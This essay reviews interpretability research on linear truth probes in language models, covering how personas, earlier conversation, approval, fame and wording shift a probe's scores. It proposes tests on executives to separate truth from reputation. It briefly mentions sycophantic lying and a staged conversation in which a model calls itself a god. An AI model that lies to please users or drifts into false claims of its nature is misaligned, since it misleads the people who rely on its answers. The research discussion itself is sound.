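The most direct test is *Persona Perspectives*, by Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee of the University of Chicago. They trained truth probes on 9,192 statements from 1,149 Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. A language model wrote well-known facts from each article, then changed a detail to make false versions. For example, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in the true version and a romantic comedy in the false one. They trained separate morality probes on 8,000 first-person descriptions of actions, arranged in matched pairs. In one pair, the narrator tells a supervisor that they are too sick to work, which is true in one description and a lie in the other.

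The researchers trained the probes on the model with no system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. They then kept the probes fixed and added a one-sentence system prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican." The main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

For each task they built three kinds of probe, in case one learned an accidental feature of the training sentences. One was ordinary logistic regression. Another used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. The third combined the activations for hand-picked words, such as "true" and "accurate" on one side and "false" and "mistaken" on the other.

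Without a persona, the truth probes correctly classified 94% to 99% of new uncontroversial statements, and the morality probes correctly classified about 99% of new actions. The personas had little effect on accuracy, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

Contested items gave very different results. The researchers used 360 truth claims on 12 topics, including climate change and election integrity, and 300 actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. They expected liberals to endorse half of each set and conservatives to endorse the other half. Depending on the probe, the median probability of "acceptable" for the conservative actions was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative persona.

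For the liberal truth claims, the logistic regression probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. The sparse-autoencoder probe's medians were 68% and 75%. Under the conservative persona, the median was well below 50% for all three probes. The probes' weights stayed the same, so the model's activations for these sentences must have changed.

Most of the truth claims concern disputed facts. Whether massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election doesn't depend on anyone's politics, so a probe that rates the claim as more likely when the model plays a conservative isn't simply measuring truth. Judging the actions is more like judging "Marsh is a good CEO", and a relativist might accept a different correct answer for each persona. But the probes that scored the actions were trained on behaviour labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The study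 didn't apply a truth probe to moral claims, so it supports a conclusion about Marsh only by analogy.

Many conservative truth claims, however, stayed on the "untrue" side even under the conservative persona. Similarly, the model rarely denied climate change in its answers, even when playing a conservative. Strong evidence in the training text may limit how far a persona can move some scores. The figures for Marsh's shareholder returns might have this effect on the score for a sentence about returns, though perhaps not on the score for a verdict on her.

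Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the tests on seven more models with up to 70 billion parameters. The scores generally moved towards the persona's politics, but in Gemma 3 4B, one truth probe's scores for conservative claims moved significantly in the opposite direction.

### What "good" goes with under each persona

Even without a persona, the scores leaned liberal. The probes rated most of the liberal truth claims as true and nearly all of the liberal actions as acceptable. When asked directly, the model also tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Part of the lean on truth claims could be accuracy, since the scientific evidence favours the liberal side on climate change, for example. That explanation is less convincing for gun ownership or abortion, where much of the disagreement is about values.

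The researchers also examined how the model represents the word "good". They subtracted the activations for negative words from those for their positive opposites and averaged ten such differences to get a good–bad axis. They built a liberal–conservative axis in the same way and measured where 9,493 common words fell on each. They recomputed the axes and the words' activations for each instruction, which they did not do for the truth probes.

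| Instruction | Correlation between the "liberal" and "good" ends |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| "Respond as a helpful AI assistant" | 0.21 |
| Liberal persona | 0.75 |
| Conservative persona | −0.79 |

Words closer to "liberal" are usually closer to "good" under the liberal persona and farther from it under the conservative one. Other evaluative words shifted too. The cosine similarity between "liberal" and "successful" went from 0.40 under the liberal persona to −0.45 under the conservative one, and the similarities for "strong" and "wise" also changed sign. People use these words about executives, so a model playing an investor might represent "good CEO" differently from one playing a union representative, though no one has tested personas of that kind.

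The changes resemble differences in how liberals and conservatives write. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word2vec models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Across 528 pairs of axes, the liberal–conservative differences in these vectors had a correlation of 0.67 with the differences between the personas in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona's verdict on Marsh may therefore depend on what people who resemble the persona have written about executives.

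With no system prompt, the model's representations of "liberal" and "good" were almost unrelated, yet the probes still favoured liberal positions. A model's truth scores can therefore be politically slanted even if its representations of individual words show no slant.

### What the user has already said

There is less evidence on whether a probe follows the user's opinion. Sycophantic lying shows that users can influence what a model says, but not that they change the truth score a probe gives to an evaluation. The closest evidence is from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), which tested how earlier sentences affect the score of a later one.

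In one example, the model reads a question about whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. It then reads premises, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere", each marked "correct" or "incorrect", and a probe then scores one of the answers. The models, Llama 2 and OLMo with 7 or 13 billion parameters, are old by current standards.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave answers an average score of 0.50 when no premise came first. The average rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. These changes are reasonable, but irrelevant text also affected the scores. On average, premises made of random characters moved the score about as much as the real ones, and unrelated sentences moved it 90% as much. Training the probe with premises present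 reduced these effects to roughly half. A user's message could therefore change Marsh's score even if the message has nothing to do with her.

Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model accepts what the text asserts or relies on its own assessment. If it accepts the text, marking a supporting premise "incorrect" should make the answer less likely; if it relies on its own assessment, the marking shouldn't matter. The instruction-trained version of OLMo was more sensitive to the marking in its later layers than the version without that training. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

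In another experiment, moving the activations for premises backwards along the truth direction in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lowered the scores of answers that depended on those premises by up to about ten percentage points. If the model represents "Marsh drove away our best engineers" as true because a user said it, that may lower the score for "Marsh is a good CEO". But the premises in these experiments were descriptions and scientific facts, not users' opinions of people.

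### Scores that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model can also take on a persona as a conversation develops, without an explicit instruction. They trained probes to identify factual answers to yes-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, then gave the model prewritten conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

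They measured the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers, added up over the questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)],

where φ is the probe's output before the sigmoid. If the correct answer gets 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores switch, it adds −3.

The margin stayed positive throughout the conversations for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, meaning the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions related to the chakra conversation, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

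One possible explanation is that the probes detect which answer the model is supposed to give. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers. Scores on a factuality direction and an ethics direction both reversed. They then retrained the factuality probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the facts in both cases. Its scores still reversed during the longer conversations. They didn't repeat the longer conversations with the ethics direction, which would have come closer to testing evaluations.

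The probes in *Persona Perspectives* read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. In training, the true statements were also the ones an assistant would normally affirm, so under a persona the probes might be detecting the reply the character is about to give. Lampinen and colleagues' retrained probe makes the expected reply less likely to be the whole explanation, but opposite day is only one way of separating a fact from that reply.

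The role a model plays seems to affect the scores more than the topic does. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A science fiction story about a conscious model with the same name had a much smaller effect. The reversals were stronger in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the 12-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change. These results come from only a few conversations and mostly one family of models, so we can't assume that this trend continues in the largest current systems.

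A probe might score the claim "Marsh is a good CEO" differently after the model has spent ten messages drafting her letters to shareholders than after it has spent ten messages drafting a strike notice. This could happen even if the probe performed perfectly on general facts in both conversations.

### When a probe learns a character's opinion

The earlier case for contrast-consistent search was that it could find what a model knows without labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that its training objective can't distinguish knowledge from anybody's opinions. Let h be 1 for every executive an investor considers good and 0 for the others. A probe that follows the investor gives "Yes" the probability h and "No" the probability 1 − h. Its loss is

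[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

which is the lowest possible value. If h instead records the union representative's verdicts, the loss is also 0. A real linear probe can't reproduce every set of verdicts, so the one it learns depends partly on which opinion is most prominent in the activations.

One experiment used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The prompts introduced a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and mostly failed to predict whether the review itself was positive or negative.

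The researchers offer another explanation for this result in a footnote. In each prompt, Alice's opinion and the proposed answer both contained either "positive" or "negative", so the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. With a model trained to follow instructions, they got a similarly clear result only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

They also tried a less obvious version, in which the model had to identify the topic of a text. In the examples it saw first, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent search probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. The probes differed only in the random numbers used to start training. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* failed to reproduce this result in Mistral-7B, where most probes gave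 correct answers.

Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Such labels are enough to stop the probe from following Alice's opinion on film reviews, but labelling claims about Marsh would itself introduce somebody's opinion.

### Probes for opinions as such

Farquhar and colleagues expected language models to represent the beliefs of political groups and famous people, because this would help the models predict text. Kim, Evans and Schein have since reported evidence of this in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write from the perspectives of US lawmakers, and trained probes on the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The probes predicted each lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score,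 a standard measure of ideology based on voting records.

The same probes predicted the political slant of news outlets when the models imitated those outlets, without further training. Changing the activations along the probes' directions made the models' answers more liberal or more conservative. These results concern real public figures, and voting records provide ground truth, but a lawmaker's political position doesn't show how well she does her job. A similar probe for Marsh might predict what she would say about redundancies without measuring whether she handles them well.

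An older study of US senators shows how a model may draw on reputation. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used a model's comparisons of pairs of senators to place them all on a liberal–conservative scale. This scale predicted people's ratings of the senators' ideology better than DW-NOMINATE, which is based on voting records. Senators who vote against their own party because they consider a bill too moderate appear more centrist on DW-NOMINATE, but the model placed them near the extremes. Reputation was arguably a better guide to these senators' ideology than their voting records. A model might likewise pick up something useful from Marsh's reputation, but the probe's score would still depend on who had written about her.

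In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang tested what models represent about the opinions of 22 demographic groups. Their probes' estimates matched the distribution of people's answers 52% to 66% better than the models' outputs did. They also found features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the models' answers closer to or further from those groups' opinions.

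A probe of this kind could give Marsh a score with a clear meaning. If 75 of 100 surveyed investors call her a good CEO, a probe for investors' opinions should return 0.75. A probe for her employees' opinions might correctly return 0.3. Surveys of the two groups would provide the ground truth. An ordinary truth probe's score of 0.8 can't be interpreted as any group's answer, even if it happens to be close to one.

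Recognising an opinion is different from holding it. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, trained probes to classify statements as left-leaning or right-leaning on economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. At the best layers, average accuracy was between 92% and 96% in each of eight models. They describe this as a way to uncover a model's internal political states, but their labels record the leaning of the statement, not whether the model agrees with it. A person can recognise a proposal to raise taxes as left-wing and oppose it. Similarly, a model could represent "Marsh is a good CEO" as something investors say, without holding that opinion itself.

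### Whether a model has an opinion of its own

There is some case for treating the score with no persona and no earlier conversation as the model's own opinion. The score is repeatable, and in *Persona Perspectives* it leaned the same way as the model's answers. It also describes how the model behaves before anyone gives it a role, which is what many users will encounter.

A model with an empty system prompt still reflects its training. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises research showing that models trained on human feedback agree most closely with liberal, wealthy and well-educated respondents. Most conversational models give left-of-centre answers, although researchers can steer them to any part of the political spectrum. An earlier study, *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023), found that default answers were somewhat aligned with majority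 opinion. A model's default answer therefore doesn't simply reflect how common each opinion is in the population, and further training as an assistant can also move it away from the opinions in the training text.

The opinion also differs between models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 42 models to pretend to be members of the House of Representatives and vote on legislation. Compared with real members of Congress, the models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties. Every model got the same role-playing prompt, so the differences must come largely from how developers built and trained them. Two models might likewise disagree about Marsh without either having better information about her.

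The language of the question also matters. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that asking in a country's language moved a model's opinions closer to that country's, and did so better than existing steering methods. They measured answers, not truth scores, but a researcher who probes "Marsh is a good CEO" only in English can't assume that the score would be the same in German.

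Another possibility is that a model's notion of truth is itself a kind of persona. No single source in the training text is right about everything. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model groups together sources that tend to be accurate and share features such as a formal style. Under this proposal, the model can represent a statement as true because such sources would write it.

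They offer two kinds of evidence. When they trained the language model Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA, its share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers reduced it to 10%. Since the training questions contained no facts that would help with the others, they think the model had learned to imitate a more truthful kind of source. They also trained small models on equations from invented sources, some accurate and some not. Probes could predict whether a model would answer correctly when the same sources were reliable across different operations, but prediction was harder when sources were reliable on some operations and not others.

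If this is right, a truth probe might give Marsh a high score because the sources that are accurate about company accounts also tend to praise executives with high returns. Their accuracy about profits wouldn't make them authorities on how to weigh profits against staff turnover. A union bulletin with equally accurate figures could have less influence on the score just because its style is less formal. Joshi and colleagues didn't test evaluations, so this remains a conjecture.

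Lampinen and colleagues think their reversals fit role-play better than a change in the model's beliefs. People who adapt what they say to their company can still have opinions of their own. Someone who defends Marsh at a shareholders' meeting, for example, can privately think she is a poor CEO. The corresponding evidence in a model would be an internal verdict that stays the same while the role changes. Truth scores for general facts mostly stay the same, but the scores for contested claims in these experiments didn't. Another direction in the activations might be more stable.

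To train a probe that ignores roles, Lampinen and colleagues used the correct answers to factual questions as labels. Training a probe for the model's own opinion of executives would require labels for that opinion, which is what the probe is supposed to find out. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there isn't yet a well-defined way to establish even what a model knows, as opposed to what its developers know.

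A model's behaviour could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could ask it, in several languages and under several personas, to choose between Marsh and her rival Dunn for a job, write references for both and advise a board on their pay. If the model consistently favoured Marsh, and changing its activations along one direction changed all of those decisions, we could reasonably say it had a stable preference for her. That preference would still depend on some standard, such as shareholder return, and the union representative would have no reason to defer to it.

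## How to tell truth apart from approval, fame and plausibility

A probe could give "Marsh is a good CEO" a high score for reasons that have little to do with truth. The sentence is complimentary, it may name someone the press often writes about, and the model has read the same stock phrase about thousands of executives. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) notes that accuracy alone can't show which property a probe is using. A researcher therefore needs sentences that would score differently depending on which property the probe uses.

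### One direction for many kinds of approval

Language models represent approval in a way that a linear probe can detect. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found a single direction that mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative. Removing this direction while a model classified sentences from film reviews eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy. If guessing gets 50%, a model that had been right 90% of the time would fall to about 60%.

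Removing the sentiment direction only at commas eliminated 36% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying sentiment. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the activations there evidently held a summary of the preceding words. Tigges and colleagues found such summaries at names as well. Truth probes often score the activation at the full stop, which for "Marsh is a good CEO" probably contains a summary of the sentence's approval.

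Approval affects a truth probe's score only if the approval direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) gives some reason to expect an overlap. It compares 32 axes, built from pairs of opposites such as "beautiful" and "ugly" or "soft" and "hard", with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words. Scales that were correlated in the survey also tended to point in similar directions in the models. If the axes had been unrelated, any three dimensions would have explained about 9% of their variation. The top three explained more than 45% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the most important of them ran roughly from bad to good.

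One of the survey's scales is "true–untrue". Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped "trustworthy–untrustworthy" because it was too similar to this scale, which suggests that people rating a word as "true" were thinking of something like a true friend. A truth probe is meant to detect whether a sentence is true, so these results don't show how far the probe's output overlaps with approval.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's choices. They then computed corresponding directions for two other tasks: labelling words like "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and judging whether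 one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Positions along the original direction had a correlation of 0.96 with positions along the word direction and 0.995 with positions along the alphabet direction.

Lu and colleagues call this direction the Valence-Assent Axis. If truth probes used it, they would confuse praise with truth. But Lu and colleagues read the activations just before the model answered "support" or "oppose", or "right" or "wrong", so the direction may represent agreement, which "support" and "right" have in common. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than the correct answers. Truth probes usually read sentences the model hasn't been asked to agree with, where praise and truth could overlap less.

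The direction does influence answers about facts. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model towards "no" on a question about toads and frogs, its answer cited the differences between the animals, whereas a push towards "yes" produced an answer based on their classification. They found similar effects in all eight models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared many kinds of approval in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 227 pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, which five annotators had checked:

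| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence, manners, taste or evidence | 107 | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Descriptive | 40 | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

The models completed each phrase after "is" or "is morally". The researchers scored each completion by adding the probabilities of 14 favourable words, such as "right", and subtracting those of 14 unfavourable ones. They computed the average difference between the activations for the better and worse versions of the second kind of pair, and added it to the activations for phrases they hadn't used to compute it. In every model, adding this difference raised the scores of all three kinds of phrase, by 40% to 240% of the usual gap between the better and worse versions.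 A direction computed from moral pairs pointed much the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94.

The models therefore seem to use much the same approval signal for kindness, neat hedges and a good harvest. The attention heads most involved in moral verdicts also contributed when something good happened to a person, such as winning a raffle. The approval signal for Marsh might therefore rise with good luck as well as with good management.

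Liga and colleagues also removed ten of these heads while the models read scenarios from ETHICS, the source of the ethical statements on which truth probes did well. This reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when they removed ten random heads. Those probes could therefore probably have used general approval. But they didn't score true and false factual statements, so their study doesn't show that the shared direction raises truth scores.

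The models also matched the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time when asked which of five standards a phrase was "a matter of". A model may therefore represent the difference between judging Marsh by her returns and judging her by her treatment of staff, even if both judgments use the same approval signal.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers weaker evidence of a shared signal. Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, each to tell neutral sentences from sentences about one area of morality, such as care or loyalty. The six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common part could be general emotional intensity.

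### Familiar wording

The evidence on plausibility comes from *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, by Haller and colleagues at Meta and the University of Zurich. They altered true and false statements in ways that kept the meaning, for example by adding typos or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and negated others. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity,

exp{−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)},

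where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is lower for text that the model finds predictable. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, it closely followed how often a statement's phrases appeared in those data.

On simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. When the researchers altered the statements, AUROC fell as the perplexity of the new versions rose. They trained new probes on each altered set, so a mismatch between old probes and new wording can't fully explain the drop. Separation declined just as fast when they kept only questions that the model could answer correctly. The decline was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B, so using a larger model didn't necessarily help.

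These results show that the scores of true and false statements are harder to separate when the wording is unfamiliar, but not that familiar statements get higher scores. The difference matters because "Marsh is a good CEO" is probably more predictable than a precise sentence about her shareholders' returns. If familiarity only makes scores more reliable, that is an advantage of using the stock phrase. If familiarity also raises scores, "good CEO" could score highly for anybody.

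Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of familiarity. Translating statements into French or Spanish reduced the separation between true and false ones even though perplexity barely changed, and topics with more predictable statements weren't consistently more robust. So we can't assume that a probe will be more reliable for a famous executive just because the model has read more about her.

### Reputation in studies of named people

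No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on evaluations of named people. The closest studies predict what the public thinks of such people. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), 600 people rated some of the most-viewed figures on Wikipedia for likability and five personality traits. The researchers kept the 226 figures whom at least ten people had rated and tried to predict the ratings from GPT-3's vector for each name. They used a linear regression, which works much like a linear probe but returns a rating.

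Predicted and actual personality ratings correlated at 0.78 to 0.88 after a correction for noise in the ratings. Warren Buffett and Bill Gates were among the ten people with the highest predicted conscientiousness. A name's vector can therefore contain a lot of information about a person's reputation before the model reads anything else about them.

Much of this is a halo effect, in which people credit those they like with good traits. In the public's ratings, likability and agreeableness correlated at 0.89. Cao and Kosinski removed the part of each trait that likability, gender and year of birth could explain, then predicted what was left. The correlations between predicted and actual values fell to between 0.53 and 0.70, so the vectors contain more than general liking.

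Fame made little difference to the predictions, which were only slightly better for people with more page views (a correlation of 0.16). But everyone in the sample was famous, so we can infer little from this about lesser-known people, such as the head of a medium-sized oven company.

A model can also report reputations when prompted. In *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024), ChatGPT-4 rated the same 226 people without any training on the survey, and its ratings correlated with the public's average ratings at 0.76 to 0.87. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) trained probes to detect impressions of warmth and competence in several models' activations, and the best probes were more accurate than prompting the models.

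*Predicting leadership perception with large-scale natural language data* (Bhatia, Olivola and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the question about Marsh. It used word vectors to predict how people perceive leaders. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where Olivola works, the researchers stress that their method captures subjective impressions of leaders, not their actual qualities. A truth probe that gave Marsh 0.8 might be measuring the same kind of impression.

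### A proposed test on executives

Nobody has run the test proposed here, so this section can only predict its results. A researcher would choose about 100 real executives and write eight core sentences for each: the office held, a measured result, an evaluation by a stated standard, the bare evaluation ("She is a good CEO"), its negation, its contrary, an attributed evaluation, and the bare evaluation with an invented name. The researcher would also add other factual claims, some flattering and some unflattering, with true and false examples of each.

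Suppose Marsh is well known, the press mostly praises her, and 30% of her employees approve of her. Laura Fenwick is an invented name. Each column of the table shows what a probe would return if it followed only that column's property.

| Sentence | Truth | Approval | Fame | Majority opinion in the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marsh runs a company that makes ovens." | High | Middle | High | High |
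| "Marsh's shareholders earned 14% a year." | High | High | High | High |
| "Judged only by shareholder return, Marsh is a good CEO." | High | High | High | High |
| "Marsh is a good CEO." | Disputed | High | High | High |
| "Marsh is not a good CEO." | Disputed | Low | High | Low |
| "Marsh is a bad CEO." | Disputed | Low | High | Low |
| "Most of Marsh's employees approve of her." | Low | High | High | Depends on the coverage |
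| "Laura Fenwick is a good CEO." | No basis for a verdict | High | Low | Middle |
| "Marsh's shareholders earned 40% a year." (false) | Low | High | High | Low |
| "Marsh lost 31% of her staff in a year." (true) | High | Low | High | High |
| "Marsh lost 70% of her staff in a year." (false) | Low | Low | High | Low |

The sentences about returns and staff losses separate truth from approval. The effect of truth is the average weighted sum for the two true sentences minus the average for the two false ones. The effect of approval is the average for the flattering pair minus the average for the unflattering pair. The made-up probe with a weight of 0.6 on approval could give weighted sums of 2.4 for the true 14%, 0.2 for the false 40%, 0 for the true 31% and −2.2 for the false 70%. The effect of truth is then 2.2 and the effect of approval is 2.4. This probe still ranks true above false in three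 of the four possible comparisons, an AUROC of 0.75, so a researcher who checked only accuracy could miss that approval has the larger effect.

Truth and majority opinion are harder to separate, because the press usually gets an executive's job and results right. The test should therefore include facts that journalists often get wrong. If most journalists write that an executive founded a company she actually joined in its third year, a probe that tracks press coverage will score "She founded the company" as true.

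The sentence with a stated standard needs a set of four versions:

| Standard | "Marsh is a good CEO" | "Marsh is a bad CEO" |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only by shareholder return | True | False |
| Judged only by staff retention | False | True |

As with the ethical statements, a probe that responded to only one part of the sentence would have an AUROC of 0.5. But a low AUROC would be ambiguous, since truth probes already do poorly on statements that require several steps of reasoning. The researcher should first check that the model can answer these questions correctly.

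An invented name can suggest a gender, an age or a nationality, so the researcher should average over many of them. Real but obscure executives would make a useful comparison, because the model may treat an unfamiliar combination of names as a fictional character.

The choice of executives matters as much as the wording. If the executives with high returns all have good reputations, no analysis can separate returns from reputation. The sample should include successful executives whom the press dislikes and unsuccessful ones whom it admires.

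The training statements should include negations, as in Bürger and colleagues' repair. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also recommends scoring every condition with one fixed direction before interpreting any difference as a change in the model. The researcher should therefore train the probe once, check it on known facts in the same format, and leave it unchanged. The prompt should also stay the same and include no persona. In Liga and colleagues' study, the features that seemed to detect moral content mostly responded to the word "morally", even when it followed a phrase about a harvest.

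### Controlling for tone, polls and fame

Subtracting the weighted sum for "is not a good CEO" from the one for "is a good CEO" cancels some of the effect of fame. Suppose the sum for "is a good CEO" is 1.2 for Marsh and 0.5 for an obscure executive, and the sum for "is not a good CEO" is 0.4 for Marsh and −0.3 for the other executive. Both of Marsh's sums are 0.7 higher, perhaps because she is famous, but subtracting one sum from the other gives 0.8 for each executive.

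*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses a similar idea on film reviews. The researchers added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to each prompt. Contrast-consistent search learned to detect these words, and its accuracy on the reviews was 53%. The researchers then grouped prompts by the average activation of each pair of answers and adjusted each group separately. This raised accuracy to 77%, compared with 94% for logistic regression trained on labels. The method removes distractions that the two answers share, so it wouldn't remove approval, which changes between "good" and "not good".

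For approval, the researcher can use a regression across executives. Let D be the difference between the two weighted sums:

D = a + b₁ × tone + b₂ × poll rating + b₃ × fame + b₄ × return lead − b₅ × excess turnover.

Tone is the average sentiment of articles about the executive, and fame could be the logarithm of Wikipedia page views, as in Cao and Kosinski's study. The last two terms compare shareholder return and staff turnover with those at similar companies. If b₁ and b₂ are large and the last two terms don't improve the fit, the probe is tracking reputation.

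If the record does matter, the regression can suggest whose standard the score resembles. Suppose b₄ is 0.4 and b₅ is 0.1. The implied weight on returns is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which is just enough to make Marsh a good CEO. With the coefficients reversed, the weight would be 0.2, much closer to the union representative's view. This wouldn't show that either standard is correct, but a user would learn more from it than from a score of 0.8.

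One weakness of the regression is that it can't easily separate the effects of closely correlated predictors. In the public's ratings, likability and agreeableness are correlated at 0.89, which makes the variance of each one's estimated coefficient 1/(1 − 0.89²), or about 4.8, times what it would be if they were unrelated. The researcher would need nearly five times as many executives for the same precision.

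Controlling for reputation can also remove evidence about performance. If Marsh got her good press because of high returns, part of her reputation reflects her performance. A regression that holds press tone constant discards this evidence, so a small b₄ wouldn't prove that the probe is insensitive to performance.

"Tone" can also mean either how positive an article sounds or whether it favours the executive (its stance). "Marsh's brutal cuts saved the company" uses harsh language but favours her. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) found that models' sentiment labels agreed more with their labels for emotional tone than with their labels for stance. The researcher should therefore measure emotional tone and stance separately.

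### Erasing the approval direction

Linear concept erasure removes a concept from an activation by subtracting the part that lies along the concept's direction. If v is the approval direction, scaled to length 1, the erased activation is

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (3, 1), then v·h is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times v from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with v is 0. A probe applied to the erased activation can no longer use the component along v.

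The approval direction should come from text with no truth value, such as the phrases "a brilliant chief executive" and "a hopeless chief executive", which make no claim about anyone. If the researcher used true praise and false criticism, the direction would also encode truth, and erasing it would make the probe less accurate.

Suppose erasing the approval direction shrinks the difference between the probe's scores for "Marsh is a good CEO" and "Marsh is not a good CEO" from 0.8 to 0.1, while the probe's accuracy on company facts stays at 95%. This would be good evidence that the original difference came mostly from approval. Erasing random directions of the same kind should have little effect on the difference or the accuracy.

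The outcome is harder to interpret if the truth and approval directions overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, erasing approval also reduces the effect of a change along the truth direction to 1 − 0.6² = 64% of its original size. The test on facts shows whether this has happened. If accuracy on that test falls sharply, a smaller difference between Marsh's scores could come from removing truth, approval or both.

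Erasing one direction may also leave some approval behind. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment, because the model may represent sentiment differently depending on how a text uses it. A researcher can check by training a new probe to separate praise from criticism on the activations after erasure. If the new probe does better than chance, the researcher can erase its direction too and check again. Each round removes more approval but also risks removing more of whatever else distinguishes a good executive from a bad one.

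### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did with Spanish translations. It is easy to misuse here. If the researcher adds the approval direction v, multiplied by some strength s, at the layer that the probe reads, the weighted sum changes by

s(w·v)

for every sentence. This follows from the formula for the probe and tells us nothing about how the model works.

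The researcher should instead add approval at an earlier point and read the score later. Kozlowski and Boutyline did something similar by changing only the activations for the word the model was about to rate. In their experiments, pushing a word along one axis also changed its ratings on other axes, in proportion to the cosine similarity between them. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" should also make the model more likely to call it soft. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

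For executives, the researcher could add approval to the name "Marsh" in "Marsh runs a company that makes ovens" and read the probe at the full stop. The score should stay the same, because liking Marsh doesn't make the sentence more true. If the score rises, approval is affecting the probe's scores for facts.

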